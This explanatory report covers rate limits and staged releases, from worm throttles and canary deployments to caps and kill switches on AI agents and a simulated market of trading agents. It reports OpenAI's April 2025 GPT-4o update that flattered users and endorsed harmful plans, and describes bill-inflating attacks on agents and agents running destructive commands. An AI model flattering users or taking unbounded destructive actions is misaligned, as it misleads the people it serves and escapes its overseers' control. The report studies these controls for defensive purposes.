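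The evidence on false alarms is encouraging but preliminary. Researchers who ran the throttle on their own machines reported no problems. Twycross and Williamson also recorded traffic on HP's internal network and fed it through a simulated throttle. Most of it passed without delay, and the throttle flagged no legitimate traffic as a worm.

HP later built a similar feature into its network equipment, where false alarms seem to have been more common. In *Connection-rate filtering* (2014), a thread on the company's support forum, one user says the feature works well but advises starting with low settings to avoid being overwhelmed by false positives, and probably excluding the servers that assign addresses and look up names.

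In a version for Windows servers, the alarm started by default at 160 queued requests and ended when the queue fell below 100, according to HP's manual. With a single threshold, a queue hovering around it would keep switching the alarm on and off.

A worm that tries less than one new address a second never builds up a queue, so the throttle neither slows it nor detects it. It can still try up to 86,400 addresses a day. A worm writer who knows how the throttle works can keep the worm below the cap, though it will then spread more slowly.

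### When only some machines have a throttle

Twycross and Williamson also released Nimda on an isolated network of 16 vulnerable Windows machines. They varied how many had a throttle and ran each test ten times.

| Machines with a throttle | Spread of Nimda | Worm traffic |
|---|---|---|
| None | All 16 infected in just over 20 minutes | Normal |
| 25% | All 16 infected slightly sooner | Down about 25% |
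| 50% | All 16 infected slightly sooner | Down by more than half |
| 75% | About half infected in 20 minutes, and not all after 70 | Down about 90% |
| All | No spread | Quickly fell to zero |

Throttling up to half the machines didn't slow the worm at all, but it reduced the traffic. Less traffic is useful because worms also do damage by overloading networks, as Nimda did when its connection requests crashed routers and firewalls.

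*Taxonomy and Effectiveness of Worm Defense Strategies* (Brumley, Liu and colleagues, 2005) calculates how much a worm should slow down in a large network when only some machines have a throttle. Suppose a fraction *α* of vulnerable machines have a throttle so strict that they infect no others. The remaining machines spread the worm as before, so the overall rate falls to 1 − *α* of its original value and the worm takes 1/(1 − *α*) times as long to spread. Covering half the machines doubles the time, and covering 90% increases it tenfold.

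The HP result for 75% roughly fits this formula, which predicts that the worm would take four times as long to spread. The result for 50% doesn't fit, since the formula predicts about 40 minutes. Sixteen machines are too few to test the formula reliably, and it assumes that a worm picks its targets at random, whereas Nimda targeted nearby addresses more often.

Owners also have little reason to install a throttle, because it protects other people's machines and not their own. In Brumley and colleagues' simulations of Code Red, a 2001 worm, machines with a throttle became infected as often as those without one. A home user gains almost nothing from a throttle, but a company with thousands of computers gains something because the throttle on each machine helps protect the others.

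In *HP Shelves Virus Throttler Program*, a post on the technology forum Slashdot, longlanekid (2004) reported that HP had dropped its virus throttle because of incompatibilities with Windows. A reader in the same discussion quoted an HP executive, who said the throttle was "more difficult to sell" because it acts only after a virus has got in.

Building the limit into the operating system avoids the problem, because owners don't have to choose it. Another reader quoted Microsoft's description of a similar limit in a 2004 update to Windows XP. The limit capped the number of connection attempts still waiting for an answer and queued the rest, releasing them at a fixed rate. Ordinary programs mostly contact machines that answer, so the cap mainly slows worms that pick addresses at random and get few replies. Readers objected that a worm in control of the machine could alter Windows to remove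 the limit, and one suggested putting it in routers instead. Twycross and Williamson had designed their throttle to run on such a device too, with a separate queue for each machine behind it.

### Slower growth is still exponential

Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine* (2003), modelled worms with an equation from the study of infectious disease. If *i* is the fraction of vulnerable machines that are infected, then

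d*i*/d*t* = *βi*(1 − *i*)

The *contact rate*, *β*, is the average number of vulnerable machines that one infected machine reaches per unit of time. New infections depend on the fraction of vulnerable machines already infected, *i*, and the fraction still uninfected, 1 − *i*. At first almost every machine is uninfected, so the number of infections grows exponentially. Growth levels off as fewer uninfected machines remain.

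The solution is *i* = e^(*β*(*t* − *T*)) / (1 + e^(*β*(*t* − *T*))), where *T* is the time at which half the machines are infected.

Internet addresses then in use were 32 bits long, giving 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible addresses. If *N* machines are vulnerable and each infected machine tries *r* random addresses a second, then *β* = *rN*/2³². A throttle lowers *r*, and so *β*, but doesn't change the form of the equation. Moore and colleagues concluded that throttling every machine could cut a worm's spreading rate by up to a factor of ten, but growth would still be exponential.

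They were discussing Williamson's original proposal, which slowed connections. The version that Twycross and Williamson built would take about 11 seconds to shut down a worm trying ten addresses a second. The conclusion still holds for a worm that tries just under one address a second.

Code Red shows how much time this would gain. It infected almost 360,000 machines in 14 hours in July 2001, and Moore and colleagues simulated it at ten attempts a second. Starting from one infected machine, the equation gives these averages:

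| | 10 attempts per second | 1 attempt per second |
|---|---|---|
| Time for one machine to infect another, early on | 20 minutes | 3.3 hours |
| Time until half are infected | 4.2 hours | 42 hours |
| Infected after 24 hours | Nearly all | About 1,400 |
| Infected after 48 hours | Nearly all | About 304,000 |

The slower worm leaves people a day in which they could prevent most of the infections, but the limit achieves very little if they need two days. Moore and colleagues assumed that specialists would need at least 24 hours to develop and distribute a remedy. During the Code Red outbreak, ordinary administrators took 16 days to repair most machines, and thousands were still vulnerable after six weeks.

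How fast a worm spreads also depends a lot on luck. In 100 simulated outbreaks, the worm had infected an average of 55% of vulnerable machines after four hours, but about 80% in the worst cases. A worm that happens to find several vulnerable machines in its first few minutes stays ahead of the average from then on. Moore and colleagues therefore designed for the 95th percentile, so that a defence would work in 95 outbreaks out of 100.

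### How fast a response has to be

Moore and colleagues also calculated how quickly an automatic defence would have to act if nothing slowed the worm. Their *reaction time* covers *detection latency*, the time until a person or system notices the harm, and *response time*, the time from then until the harm stops.

One study compared two defences against worms. The first blocks all traffic from machines known to be infected, so it has to identify every infected machine separately. The second blocks any message that contains the worm's code, so identifying the worm once is enough. To keep Code Red below 1% of vulnerable machines for a day, the first defence had to react within 20 minutes and the second within two hours. An infected machine also took 20 minutes on average to find its first victim, so blocking it sooner usually prevents it from infecting another.

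Faster worms leave much less time to react. The figures below are the longest reaction times that would keep a worm to about 10% of vulnerable machines. Those for the slowest worm come from a presentation by CAIDA, an internet research group, and the others come from Moore and colleagues.

| Attempts per second | Blocking infected machines | Blocking the worm's code |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 minutes | 3 hours |
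| 100 | 3 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 1,000 | Not given | 2 minutes |

These figures assume that every network takes part and is alerted to the worm at the same moment. Partial coverage seriously weakens blocking too. With a two-hour reaction time, filters on three-quarters of customer networks still let Code Red infect more than 25% of vulnerable machines in a day. Filters at the 40 largest internet providers kept infections below 5%, because those providers carry so much of other networks' traffic.

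Even the 100 largest providers couldn't keep infections below 18% against a worm making 100 attempts a second, however quickly they reacted. They covered about 99% of the routes between vulnerable machines, but the worm spread through the rest.

### Limiting the total number of attempts

*Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms* (Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi, 2005) instead proposes limiting each computer to a total of *M* different addresses over a long period, such as a month. A computer that reaches the limit is disconnected until someone has checked it for infection.

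Suppose a fraction *p* of all addresses belong to vulnerable machines. An infected machine that tries *M* random addresses then infects *Mp* others on average. Sellke and colleagues treat the outbreak as a family tree, with the machines that each machine infects as its children. By a standard theorem, a family is certain to die out if its members have at most one child each on average, apart from the trivial case where each has exactly one. The worm is therefore certain to die out if *Mp* ≤ 1, or equivalently if *M* is at most 1/*p*.

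For Code Red, *p* is 360,000/2³², or about one address in 11,930. A cap of 11,930 attempts per machine would eventually end the outbreak. The worm's speed doesn't affect this result, because a faster worm reaches the cap sooner but doesn't infect more machines before then. Under the throttle's rate cap, a machine could make that many attempts in 3.3 hours and then continue.

A worm can infect many machines before it dies out, so a lower cap is safer. If each infected machine infects *λ* = *Mp* others on average, an outbreak that starts with ten machines reaches an average total of 10 + 10*λ* + 10*λ*² + … = 10/(1 − *λ*). The averages for Code Red are below. Sellke and colleagues calculated that the worm would stay within the totals in the last column 95% of the time.

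| Cap per machine | Infected by each machine | Average total | Total in 95% of outbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.42 | 17 | 27 or fewer |
| 7,500 | 0.63 | 27 | 50 or fewer |
| 10,000 | 0.84 | 62 | 150 or fewer |

They then simulated 1,000 outbreaks with a cap of 10,000, and the results closely matched the theory. In one unlucky run the worm infected about 300 machines, but fewer than 30 were active at any time because infected machines kept reaching the cap and being removed. The total of about 300 was still less than 0.1% of the number that Code Red actually infected.

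A monthly cap of 5,000 different addresses per computer would rarely affect ordinary users, judging by data from one laboratory. Sellke and colleagues examined 30 days of connections from 1,645 computers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Of these computers, 97% contacted fewer than 100 different addresses, and the busiest contacted about 4,000, so the cap wouldn't have stopped any of them.

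The cap works only if someone checks the machines before resetting their counters. With a cap of 10,000 and no such check, ten infected machines would become about 62 in the first month. All 62 would then start again with a full allowance, and there would be about 380 by the end of the second month.

The theorem also assumes that every machine has a cap. An infected machine without one can keep making attempts indefinitely, and Sellke and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme may need to be deployed on every machine to work best.

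The safe limit depends on how many machines are vulnerable, which nobody knows in advance. If ten times as many machines had been vulnerable to Code Red, the limit would have been 1,193 attempts, and the busiest computers at the Berkeley laboratory would have exceeded it in normal use.

A worm can also improve its odds by choosing addresses more carefully. Sellke and colleagues studied only worms that pick addresses at random from the whole internet, and left those that favour nearby machines to future work. HP's test network had 16 vulnerable machines in a block of 256 addresses, so a worm that searched only that block would find one in every 16 attempts. A cap of 5,000 would give it more than enough attempts to infect them all. Brumley and colleagues also considered worms that carry a prepared list of vulnerable machines. Almost every attempt by such a worm succeeds, so the cap would have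 to be about one new address per machine to guarantee that the worm died out.

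## Staged software releases

A software update can reach millions of machines as quickly as a worm, and so can any fault in it. In a staged release, the maker first sends the update to a small canary group and expands the release only if the measurements stay good.

Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter in its handbook on running large services, attributes most of the company's incidents to new software or settings. Testing before release can't catch every fault, because test machines differ from real ones and users do things that nobody thought to test. Waze, the navigation company, estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents (Davidovich and Chamley, *Canary analysis*, 2019).

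### From canary to full release

Suppose a company has a million users and a new version of its app.

1. The company's release software gives the new version to a random 1% of users, who are the canary. Users who still have the old version are the *control*.
2. Both groups use the app for a set period, such as an hour or a day. The company records crashes, failed requests and slow responses separately for each group.
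3. A program checks whether the canary did worse than the control over that period.
4. If the canary did clearly worse, the program stops the release and restores the old version, which engineers call a *rollback*. It may also call an engineer.
5. If the two groups look alike, the program gives the new version to more users, perhaps 10%, and repeats the wait and the comparison until everyone has it.

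Google gives the example of a faulty version that fails 20% of requests. If a canary release sends it 5% of traffic, only 1% of all requests fail. An engineer who watched only the overall error rate might mistake that 1% for ordinary trouble. Separate error rates for the two versions make the fault obvious, because the new version fails 20% of its requests and the old one almost none.

The control group also protects against misleading comparisons over time. If a company updated everyone on Monday and compared the results with Sunday's, it couldn't easily tell whether a change came from a fault or from the start of the working week. Comparing the canary with a control group over the same period avoids this problem, because the start of the week affects both groups.

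### How many failures a canary shows

A canary release to 1% of a million users reaches 10,000 people. If a fault hits 1 user in 1,000 during the first hour, it will affect about 10 people in the canary, and the chance that it affects none is about 1 in 22,000. In a release to everyone, the same fault would affect about 1,000 people in that hour.

If the fault hits only 1 user in 100,000, the canary has 0.1 failures on average and a 90% chance of having none. In that case, the company sees nothing wrong and widens the release, and about 10 of the million users run into the fault.

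If a fault hits a fraction *p* of users and the canary has *n* users, the average number of failures is *np* and the chance of seeing none is about e^(−*np*). For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, *np* has to be about 3. Detecting a fault that hits 1 user in 100,000 with that probability therefore requires a canary of about 300,000 users.

| Share of a million users | Average hit by the 1-in-1,000 fault | Average hit by the 1-in-100,000 fault | Chance of seeing the rarer fault at all |
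|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1% | 10 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 10% | 100 | 1 | 63% |
| 30% | 300 | 3 | 95% |
| 100% | 1,000 | 10 | Over 99.99% |

Because the first stage of a release reaches only a small number of users, a common fault does limited harm, but a rare one may go unnoticed.

Waiting longer can make up for a small canary, but only with some faults. If every user has a 1-in-100,000 chance of a crash each hour, 10,000 users will have about three crashes in 30 hours. But if a fault affects only one unusual model of phone and nobody in the canary owns one, waiting another month with the same group won't reveal it.

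The program also has to distinguish the fault from failures that would have happened anyway. Suppose 1 user in 500 has an unrelated failure each hour. The canary then averages 20 failures an hour, and the count will usually fall between 11 and 29 by chance. The 1-in-1,000 fault raises the average to 30. If the program halts the release at 30 failures or more, then in the first hour it catches the fault only about half the time and halts about 2% of good releases. If it repeats the check every hour for a day, a good release has roughly a 40% chance of being halted.

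A 10% canary makes the same fault unmistakable, because the fault adds 100 failures an hour to the usual 200 or so, far more than chance would. However, the fault then affects 100 people in that hour instead of 10. The 1-in-100,000 fault adds only one failure an hour even in this larger canary, and that failure would go unnoticed among the other 200 unless it left a distinctive error message.

### Choosing what to measure

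Google advises engineers to pick a few measurements, probably no more than a dozen, that closely reflect what users experience. Failed requests and slow responses are good choices for a website, but processor use is a poor one because it can rise without affecting anybody. If a canary halts too many releases by mistake, engineers tend to ignore it or switch it off.

The first stage should use the clearest signs of trouble, such as crashes, because the company knows least about the new version then and wants to expose few people to it. Later, larger stages can use subtler measurements. Timing also matters, because a version that slows down under heavy load may look fine in a canary that runs overnight, when traffic is light.

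A company that releases software 20 times a day can't wait a week at each stage. It could run several canaries at once, but Google strongly advises against this because one canary can distort another's results. The measurements also have to cover no more time than the canary has been running. If a canary runs for 30 minutes and the program checks errors over the past hour, it may count errors from before the release against the new version.

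Comparing the canary and control groups fails when they share equipment. A faulty canary might overload a database that the control also uses. Both groups then get worse, and the comparison shows little difference. Google therefore recommends also checking the service against fixed standards.

### Microsoft's Gandalf

Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, makes more than 300 software deployments a day, so when machines fail, engineers have to work out which update is responsible. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes the system that does this and stops bad updates automatically. Most of the researchers worked at Microsoft, and the results come from their own evaluation.

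An Azure update goes through three early environments: stage, canary and pilot. It then goes to a lightly used region, a busier one, and the remaining regions in two halves. Throughout the release, Azure's monitoring system, Gandalf, checks for unusual numbers of faults. It treats a fault on a machine as evidence against any update installed there beforehand, and gives more weight to recent updates. A fault that was already appearing before an update arrived counts in that update's favour. Gandalf also checks whether the machines with the fault are mostly ones that received the update. Finally, it estimates from past cases whether the damage is serious enough to stop the release.

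The system makes these judgements at two speeds. A quick check covers the hour before and the hour after each installation and produces a decision in about five minutes. A slower check uses 30 days of data and takes about three hours.

In 2018, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in software updates for the servers that host customers' virtual machines. Its alarms were correct 92.4% of the time, so about one in 13 was a false halt. Li and colleagues report that it caught 100% of bad updates, meaning that none caused a severe outage. A missed fault that caused only minor trouble would not have lowered that figure. They also report that 99.2% of the suspicious updates it blocked never reached production, which leaves out any that it failed to notice.

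Gandalf also monitored more than 1,200 regional deployments of the services that manage those machines. It raised 39 alarms, two of them false, and missed two real problems. It therefore caught 37 of the 39 real problems, or 95%. Li and colleagues report a detection rate of 99.8%, but that appears to be the share of all deployments in which Gandalf missed nothing. Even 95% is a good result for a system that approved the other deployments automatically.

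An hour of monitoring would have missed some of these faults. One network update made machines crash between 24 and 72 hours after installation, because it had left old internal software on one version of the hardware. In another case, Gandalf stopped an update in the canary environment, but the team responsible insisted that the update hadn't caused the failures, and the release manager overruled the halt. Gandalf stopped the update again in the pilot environment. This time the team investigated and found that the update was at fault, so the extra stage kept it from reaching most customers.

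Gandalf's automatic checks also cut the time to update all of Azure's machines by more than half. Engineers had previously exchanged emails to decide whether each alarm mattered, and much of the delay had come from settling these arguments, which added little safety.

### Changes that skip the stages

A company can release its software in careful stages and still cause a worldwide failure through a change it doesn't treat as software. Security companies are especially exposed to this risk because they need to respond quickly to new attacks.

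CrowdStrike makes a security program, called a sensor, that runs on its customers' computers. Its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two routes for updates. New versions of the sensor went first to CrowdStrike's own machines, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But the files that specified which suspicious behaviour the sensor should look for went straight to all customers. CrowdStrike classed these files as configuration data, not code, and relied on an automatic check of their contents.

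On 19 July 2024, a CrowdStrike check passed a faulty file, and Windows computers that loaded it crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, during which it affected an average of about 109,000 machines a minute. The total was 8.5 million, less than 1% of all Windows computers, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024).

A canary release to 1,000 machines would almost certainly have exposed this fault within minutes, because the fault didn't depend on rare hardware and a machine crashed the next time Windows sent the sensor a common kind of notification. Rolling back the update by withdrawing the file protected computers that hadn't received it but couldn't restart those that had crashed. Microsoft published instructions for repairing them by hand.

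CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) concluded that the company should stage these files too. They now go to a canary and then to larger and larger groups, with a waiting period after each step. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) adds that customers can set different schedules for test machines and critical ones, or stay on a particular version of the files. Sensors can also detect repeated crashes and switch to a safe mode automatically. A customer who holds back the files is protected against new attacks later, so the new arrangement gives up some of the speed CrowdStrike originally wanted.

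Cloudflare had a similar problem on 18 November 2025. It uses a file of traffic characteristics to judge whether a website visitor is a person or a program. According to Cloudflare (2025), its systems generated a new file every five minutes and sent it to the whole network to keep up with attackers. That morning, engineers were gradually changing permissions in the database that produced the file. The change duplicated entries in the file, pushing it past a limit of 200 characteristics. The limit was meant to control memory use, but exceeding it crashed the software that handled websites' traffic.

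Although the database change was gradual, the entire worldwide network received a bad file whenever the file came from an updated part of the database. Five minutes later, the network might receive a good one and recover. These temporary recoveries made the fault harder to diagnose, and engineers first suspected an attack. Restoring most traffic took about three hours.

Cloudflare's first list of remedies, published the same day, included stricter checks on such files and more ways to switch off features worldwide, but not staged delivery. On 5 December another rapid worldwide configuration change disrupted about 28% of the applications behind its network for around 25 minutes. Cloudflare then planned to release configuration changes in stages, with health checks and automatic rollback, as it already did with software (InfoQ, 2026).

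Cloudflare (2026) traced an outage on 20 February 2026 to one of the repairs, a change that automated a manual task as part of this plan. The company announced on 1 May that the work was complete, including a new tool for safer configuration changes (Cloudflare, 2026).

A fault can also pass through every stage without running. Google's report on its cloud outage of 12 June 2025, quoted in Willison (2025), says the company had installed new code region by region in the system that checks customers' quotas. The code ran only after a particular kind of policy change, and nobody made one during the release. When someone later added a policy with blank fields, Google's systems copied it to every region within seconds, and the quota software crashed around the world.

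A larger canary or a longer wait would have helped only if someone had made such a policy change during the release. Ventrata, a Google customer, reposted the report, which includes Google's view that a *feature flag* would have caught the fault. A feature flag is a switch that turns on new code for a few users at a time, so Google could have both installed and activated the code in stages.

### When the measurements miss the harm

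Staging can also fail even when every canary user receives the faulty version and the company measures the results as planned. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, even when they described harmful plans or false beliefs. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days, after users had posted many examples online.

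According to OpenAI's account of the episode, published that May, the model did well on the company's standard evaluations, and a small group of users who tried it in a comparison with the old version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation that measured flattery, and it decided to release the model because the other results were good.

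The comparison measured user satisfaction, so it was unsuited to detecting flattery, which people often enjoy. It would detect a crash, because crashes make users less satisfied, but a flattering model can make them more satisfied while giving them worse advice. Testing a hundred times as many users would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. The training may have had the same weakness, since OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and thought this had probably contributed to the problem.

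OpenAI said afterwards that it would test for flattery before release and would let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even if its test results were good. It also planned to let volunteers try new versions early and comment on them. These changes give more weight to human judgement, the only part of the process that had detected the problem. But a tester's sense that something is wrong can't automatically halt a release, as a crash rate can.

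### Who gets an AI model first

AI companies now also use staged releases to control who can use a powerful model. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations that build or maintain widely used software access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. This let them look for security flaws and fix them before attackers had a comparable tool. Anthropic didn't plan to offer that version to the general public.

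OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September 2026, and planned to extend it to paying ChatGPT customers within days. It also staged access to the model's hacking abilities. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers was given the full abilities.

The first users of such models are unlikely to give much warning of misuse. If 1 person in 100,000 would use a model for a serious attack, a random group of 10,000 would have only about a 10% chance of including one, and a group chosen for being trustworthy would have a much smaller chance. A first stage without incidents can show that the model works and that its safeguards don't obstruct honest work, but it is little evidence of what attackers will do later. Early access for defenders is more useful for delaying everyone else's access than for detecting misuse,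 and its value depends on how many flaws the defenders repair during the delay.

The two releases also had different defaults. Access to Mythos Preview would stay narrow unless Anthropic decided to widen it, while Astra was scheduled for public release and OpenAI would have had to intervene to stop it. Neither company is known to have published a measured threshold, such as a number of confirmed attacks, that would have automatically halted the expansion of access.

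Rollback is easier for these companies than it was for CrowdStrike, because their models run on servers they control. But rolling back a model doesn't undo an attack already carried out with it, just as restoring the old GPT-4o didn't take back the advice people had received. A company can't reliably withdraw a model it has published for anyone to download.

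## Rate limits on AI agents

Once a company has released a model, the organisations that run AI agents on it set limits of their own. Most of these cap what an agent consumes. Language models read and write text in fragments called tokens, and providers charge by the token, so a token limit also roughly limits spending. Other limits cap how many steps an agent takes, how long it runs or how often it may use a tool.

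### Limits in use in late 2026

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), a study of coding agents on engineering calculations, limited each attempt to 2 million tokens, two hours and 200 steps. One of the agent programs also had a spending limit of $75 per task, which never ended a run. In one setup, a second agent tested the first agent's code. The two agents shared the token and time limits, but each had its own 200 steps, which doubled the total steps allowed.

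The number of steps an agent takes is a poor guide to its cost. *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 incidents in which agents overran their budgets. It also reports a test in which several models ran the same task without a spending cap. Claude Haiku 4.5 took three steps and GPT-4o mini took eight, but the Claude run cost more than seven times as much. Models differ in price. Steps also differ in size, because agent programs usually send the whole conversation back to the model each time. If each step adds 5,000 tokens, the tenth step sends 50,000, and the ten steps together send 275,000.

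An attacker can run up an agent's bill by feeding it long replies that its owner then pays for repeatedly. *Persistent Billable State* (2026) tests defences against such attacks with strict, moderate and relaxed settings. The moderate settings allow 50,000 tokens a session, three tool calls a turn and 15 calls in all. A separate trigger fires if the text sent to the model grows in one turn by more than 10,000 tokens, or by more than both 2,000 tokens and three times the length of the first message. A 4,000-token web page therefore sets it off if the first message was 1,000 tokens long, but not if it was 5,000. Because the trigger measures only length, it doesn't distinguish an attacker's padding from a long but legitimate document.

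The same defences end a session once its cost passes ten cents, but the call that exceeds that limit still goes through. If a session has cost nine cents and the next call costs forty, the owner pays 49 cents. To prevent this, the software has to accurately estimate the price of each call before sending it. In a simulation of the cap that *Token Budgets* proposes, a coarse estimate let agents spend 168% of their limit with one provider and 153% with another.

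Companies also cap what their employees' agents spend. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a gateway, a program that relays a company's requests to AI models. A typical rule emails users when they reach 90% of their monthly allowance for a group of models and blocks them at 100%. Rules are on by default because nobody would notice if someone forgot to enable one. *SPOQ* (2026), a system for coordinating several coding agents, recommends a warning at 80% of the budget, a slowdown at 90% and a halt at 100%. In one of its case studies, a runaway agent spent about $15 before being detected.

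An agent that recognised a hopeless task could stop before it reached any cap. *BAGEN* (2026) tests this by asking models either to estimate the budget a task needs or to declare the task impossible. On one set of search tasks, GPT-5.2 wrongly gave up in none of 324 cases, but it also stopped none of the 41 runs that failed, so it saved no money.

### An agent in Microsoft's toolkit

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit sorts agents into four privilege levels, each with its own token bucket size and refill rate.

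| Level | Requests per second | Burst | Most in the first minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox, for new or untrusted agents | 5 | 10 | 310 |
| Standard | 20 | 40 | 1,240 |
| Privileged | 50 | 100 | 3,100 |
| Root, for infrastructure | 100 | 200 | 6,200 |

Suppose a firm adds a new research agent.

1. The agent starts in the sandbox. It can make ten requests at once and then five a second.
2. When it contacts another service, it gives its ID in the request, and the individual and shared buckets described earlier apply there. Programs that give no ID count as a single "anonymous" agent.
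3. Once the agent has used 80% of its bucket, the replies carry a warning to slow down. If it empties the bucket, the service refuses the request and tells it how many seconds to wait.
4. If the agent earns trust, the firm can promote it to the standard level. It gets a new, full bucket, so even an agent that has just used up its sandbox allowance can make 40 requests at once.
5. If the agent misbehaves, a person or a program can call the *kill switch*, which ends it immediately and records a reason, such as repeated breaches of its rate limit or an attempt to act above its level.

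The kill switch also reverses steps that the agent had begun but not finished. In Microsoft's example, the agent is proposing a code change, running tests and installing the result on a trial server, and the toolkit undoes all three. This suits software work, where most steps can be undone, but it doesn't help with actions such as sending an email, which can't be reversed.

The sandbox rate is slow for a computer, but it still allows 432,000 requests a day. It can keep an agent stuck in a loop from flooding a service, but it is too fast for anyone to read what the agent is doing.

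### Budget limits and safety limits

Microsoft presents these controls as protection against rogue agents, but they use the same token bucket that protects servers from heavy traffic. Whether a limit works as a safety measure depends mostly on what it counts, rather than on the mechanism. *SPOQ*, whose agents run commands directly on the host computer, warns that a model might invent a command that deletes every file. Such a command takes one step and a few tokens, so an agent could run it with 99% of its budget left.

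Budget limits give some protection, since an agent that has run out of tokens can't do anything more. But owners set these limits according to how much they are willing to spend, and raise them when they interrupt useful work. A safety limit has to count something closer to the harm, such as the value of orders placed or the number of files deleted. Payment limits for agents, covered earlier, limit both spending and harm because the harm in that case is the money lost.

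*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reviewed 15 academic designs for trading agents built on language models. None describes a way to halt trading without first querying the model, even though the harms of trading agents are well understood and rules for limiting them have long existed. Seven of the designs come with published code, and none of that code enforces a loss or position limit outside the model. One popular design takes about four minutes to reach a decision, so a halt that waits for its output is likely to come too late.

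### A simulated market of trading agents

Wang and Saxena then measured how much harm the lack of these limits could do, starting with how models trade. They gave GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash 108 market situations, three times each. In each one, the model held 300 shares and had to buy, sell or hold. Half the situations included an unsourced headline about regulators investigating the company. DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time the headline appeared, and Luna sold 77% of the time. When the models sold, they nearly always sold all their shares.

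Without the headline, the models differed. Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold after large falls if its shares were already losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall but sometimes sold.

The researchers put up to 800 agents with these habits into a simulated market for one share, worth $100 throughout. Each agent held 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes, at staggered times. *Value traders* bought 80 shares a second for every dollar that the price was below $100. Ten minutes into each simulated hour, one of three shocks began:

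- the fake headline, which lowered the price by only 0.1% if no agents were present;
- a program that sold 120,000 shares over ten minutes, which alone lowered it by 2.6%;
- an "outside crash" like that of May 2010, in which a program sold 220,000 shares over five minutes and alone lowered it by 9.2%.

The size of these falls depends on how fast the shares are sold. A program that sells 120,000 shares in ten minutes sells 200 a second, and the value traders buy that many when the price is $2.50 too low. If 400 agents sell the same 120,000 shares within their four-minute cycle, they sell 500 a second, and the same calculation gives a fall of $6.25. The simulated price fell further, by 9.6% on average, probably in part because each agent sells its 300 shares all at once and the simulated market becomes easier to move as it grows more volatile.

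Wang and Saxena define a flash crash as a fall of at least 5%. After the headline, 100 DeepSeek agents caused a flash crash in 2% of runs, 150 agents in 30% and 200 agents in 92%. With 300 or more, every run had a flash crash, whichever model the agents used.

They tested three controls. The *fast path* freezes all new orders for ten minutes if the price drops unusually far within a minute. The *hard limits* cap each agent at 300 shares and stop it from trading once it has lost 3% of a full position. Both work without input from the model. *Source corroboration* lets an agent act on a headline only if a second source confirms it, so it checks information rather than directly limiting trading. Each figure below is the deepest price fall, averaged over 50 runs with 400 DeepSeek agents.

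| Controls | Fake headline | Selling program | Outside crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Fast path only | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard limits only | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Corroboration only | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| All three | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

With hard limits alone, 6% of the headline runs still crashed because the agents sold before any of them had lost money. Corroboration eliminated the headline's effect but did not affect agents reacting to prices.

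Corroboration can also fail for some agents, for example when a second news site copies the first. When it failed for a random quarter of 800 agents, the headline crashed the market in 80% to 100% of runs. When it failed for half of 400 agents, the market crashed in 88% of runs. Both cases left about 200 agents unprotected, and 200 agents alone were enough to crash the market in most runs, so protecting three-quarters of a population achieved very little. With the fast path and hard limits also switched on, the market did not crash in any run, even when corroboration failed for half of the agents.

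The fast path can also halt agents when the market is calm. It triggers when the price falls by more than three times its normal one-minute variation. In the simulation, that is less than 25 cents, and a single 300-share sale moves a calm market by 12 cents. In an hour without any shock, 400 DeepSeek agents set off 0.6 false halts on average, and 400 Gemini agents set off 2.4. Each halt lasts ten minutes, so Gemini's agents would be frozen for up to 24 minutes of every hour. Raising the threshold to five times the normal variation cut the false halts to 0.2 and 1.5 an hour. Together with the hard limits, the higher threshold still kept every fall within 1.5 percentage points of the fall without agents.

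The controls also cut the Gemini agents' trading from 9.8% of their holdings an hour to 4.1%. Most of that drop seems to have come from the 300-share cap, which prevented them from buying at all. With a cap of 600 shares, they traded as much as before.

### Stopping an agent without selling its shares

Many investors use a *stop-loss*, an order that sells automatically when the price falls to a set level. Wang and Saxena tried one at the same 3% loss that triggered their hard limit. The stop-loss turned 400 of 450 shocks into collapses in which the share price fell by more than half. The first agents to lose 3% sold, which pushed the price down until other agents had also lost 3% and sold. Stop-loss orders bypassed the fast path, so it couldn't prevent this. Even with it on, the outside crash became a collapse in all 150 runs.

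A limit that only stops the agent adds no selling, so one agent's limit doesn't trigger another's. It does leave the investor holding a falling share, but selling without controls can be worse. When the researchers cut the share's true value by 8%, agents without controls drove the price about 10% below the new value. Their investors ended 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points worse off than if they had held on. With the fast path and hard limits, the price settled almost exactly at the new value.

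The simulation favours holding, though, because its value traders always know the right price and never run out of money. In real crashes such buyers have sometimes withdrawn, as they did from many shares in May 2010. The case against automatic selling looks stronger than the case that holding is safe, because one sale can trigger the next whether or not prices later recover.

The simulated market was also thin. In a market five times deeper, it took 1,500 agents to cause a crash in every run. That is about 1% of the agent-run trading accounts that the broker Robinhood reported in September 2026, but those agents would all have to hold the same share and react the same way. When the researchers gave the agents five different investing styles, 200 DeepSeek agents caused a crash in only 4% of headline runs, but 400 still caused one in every run.

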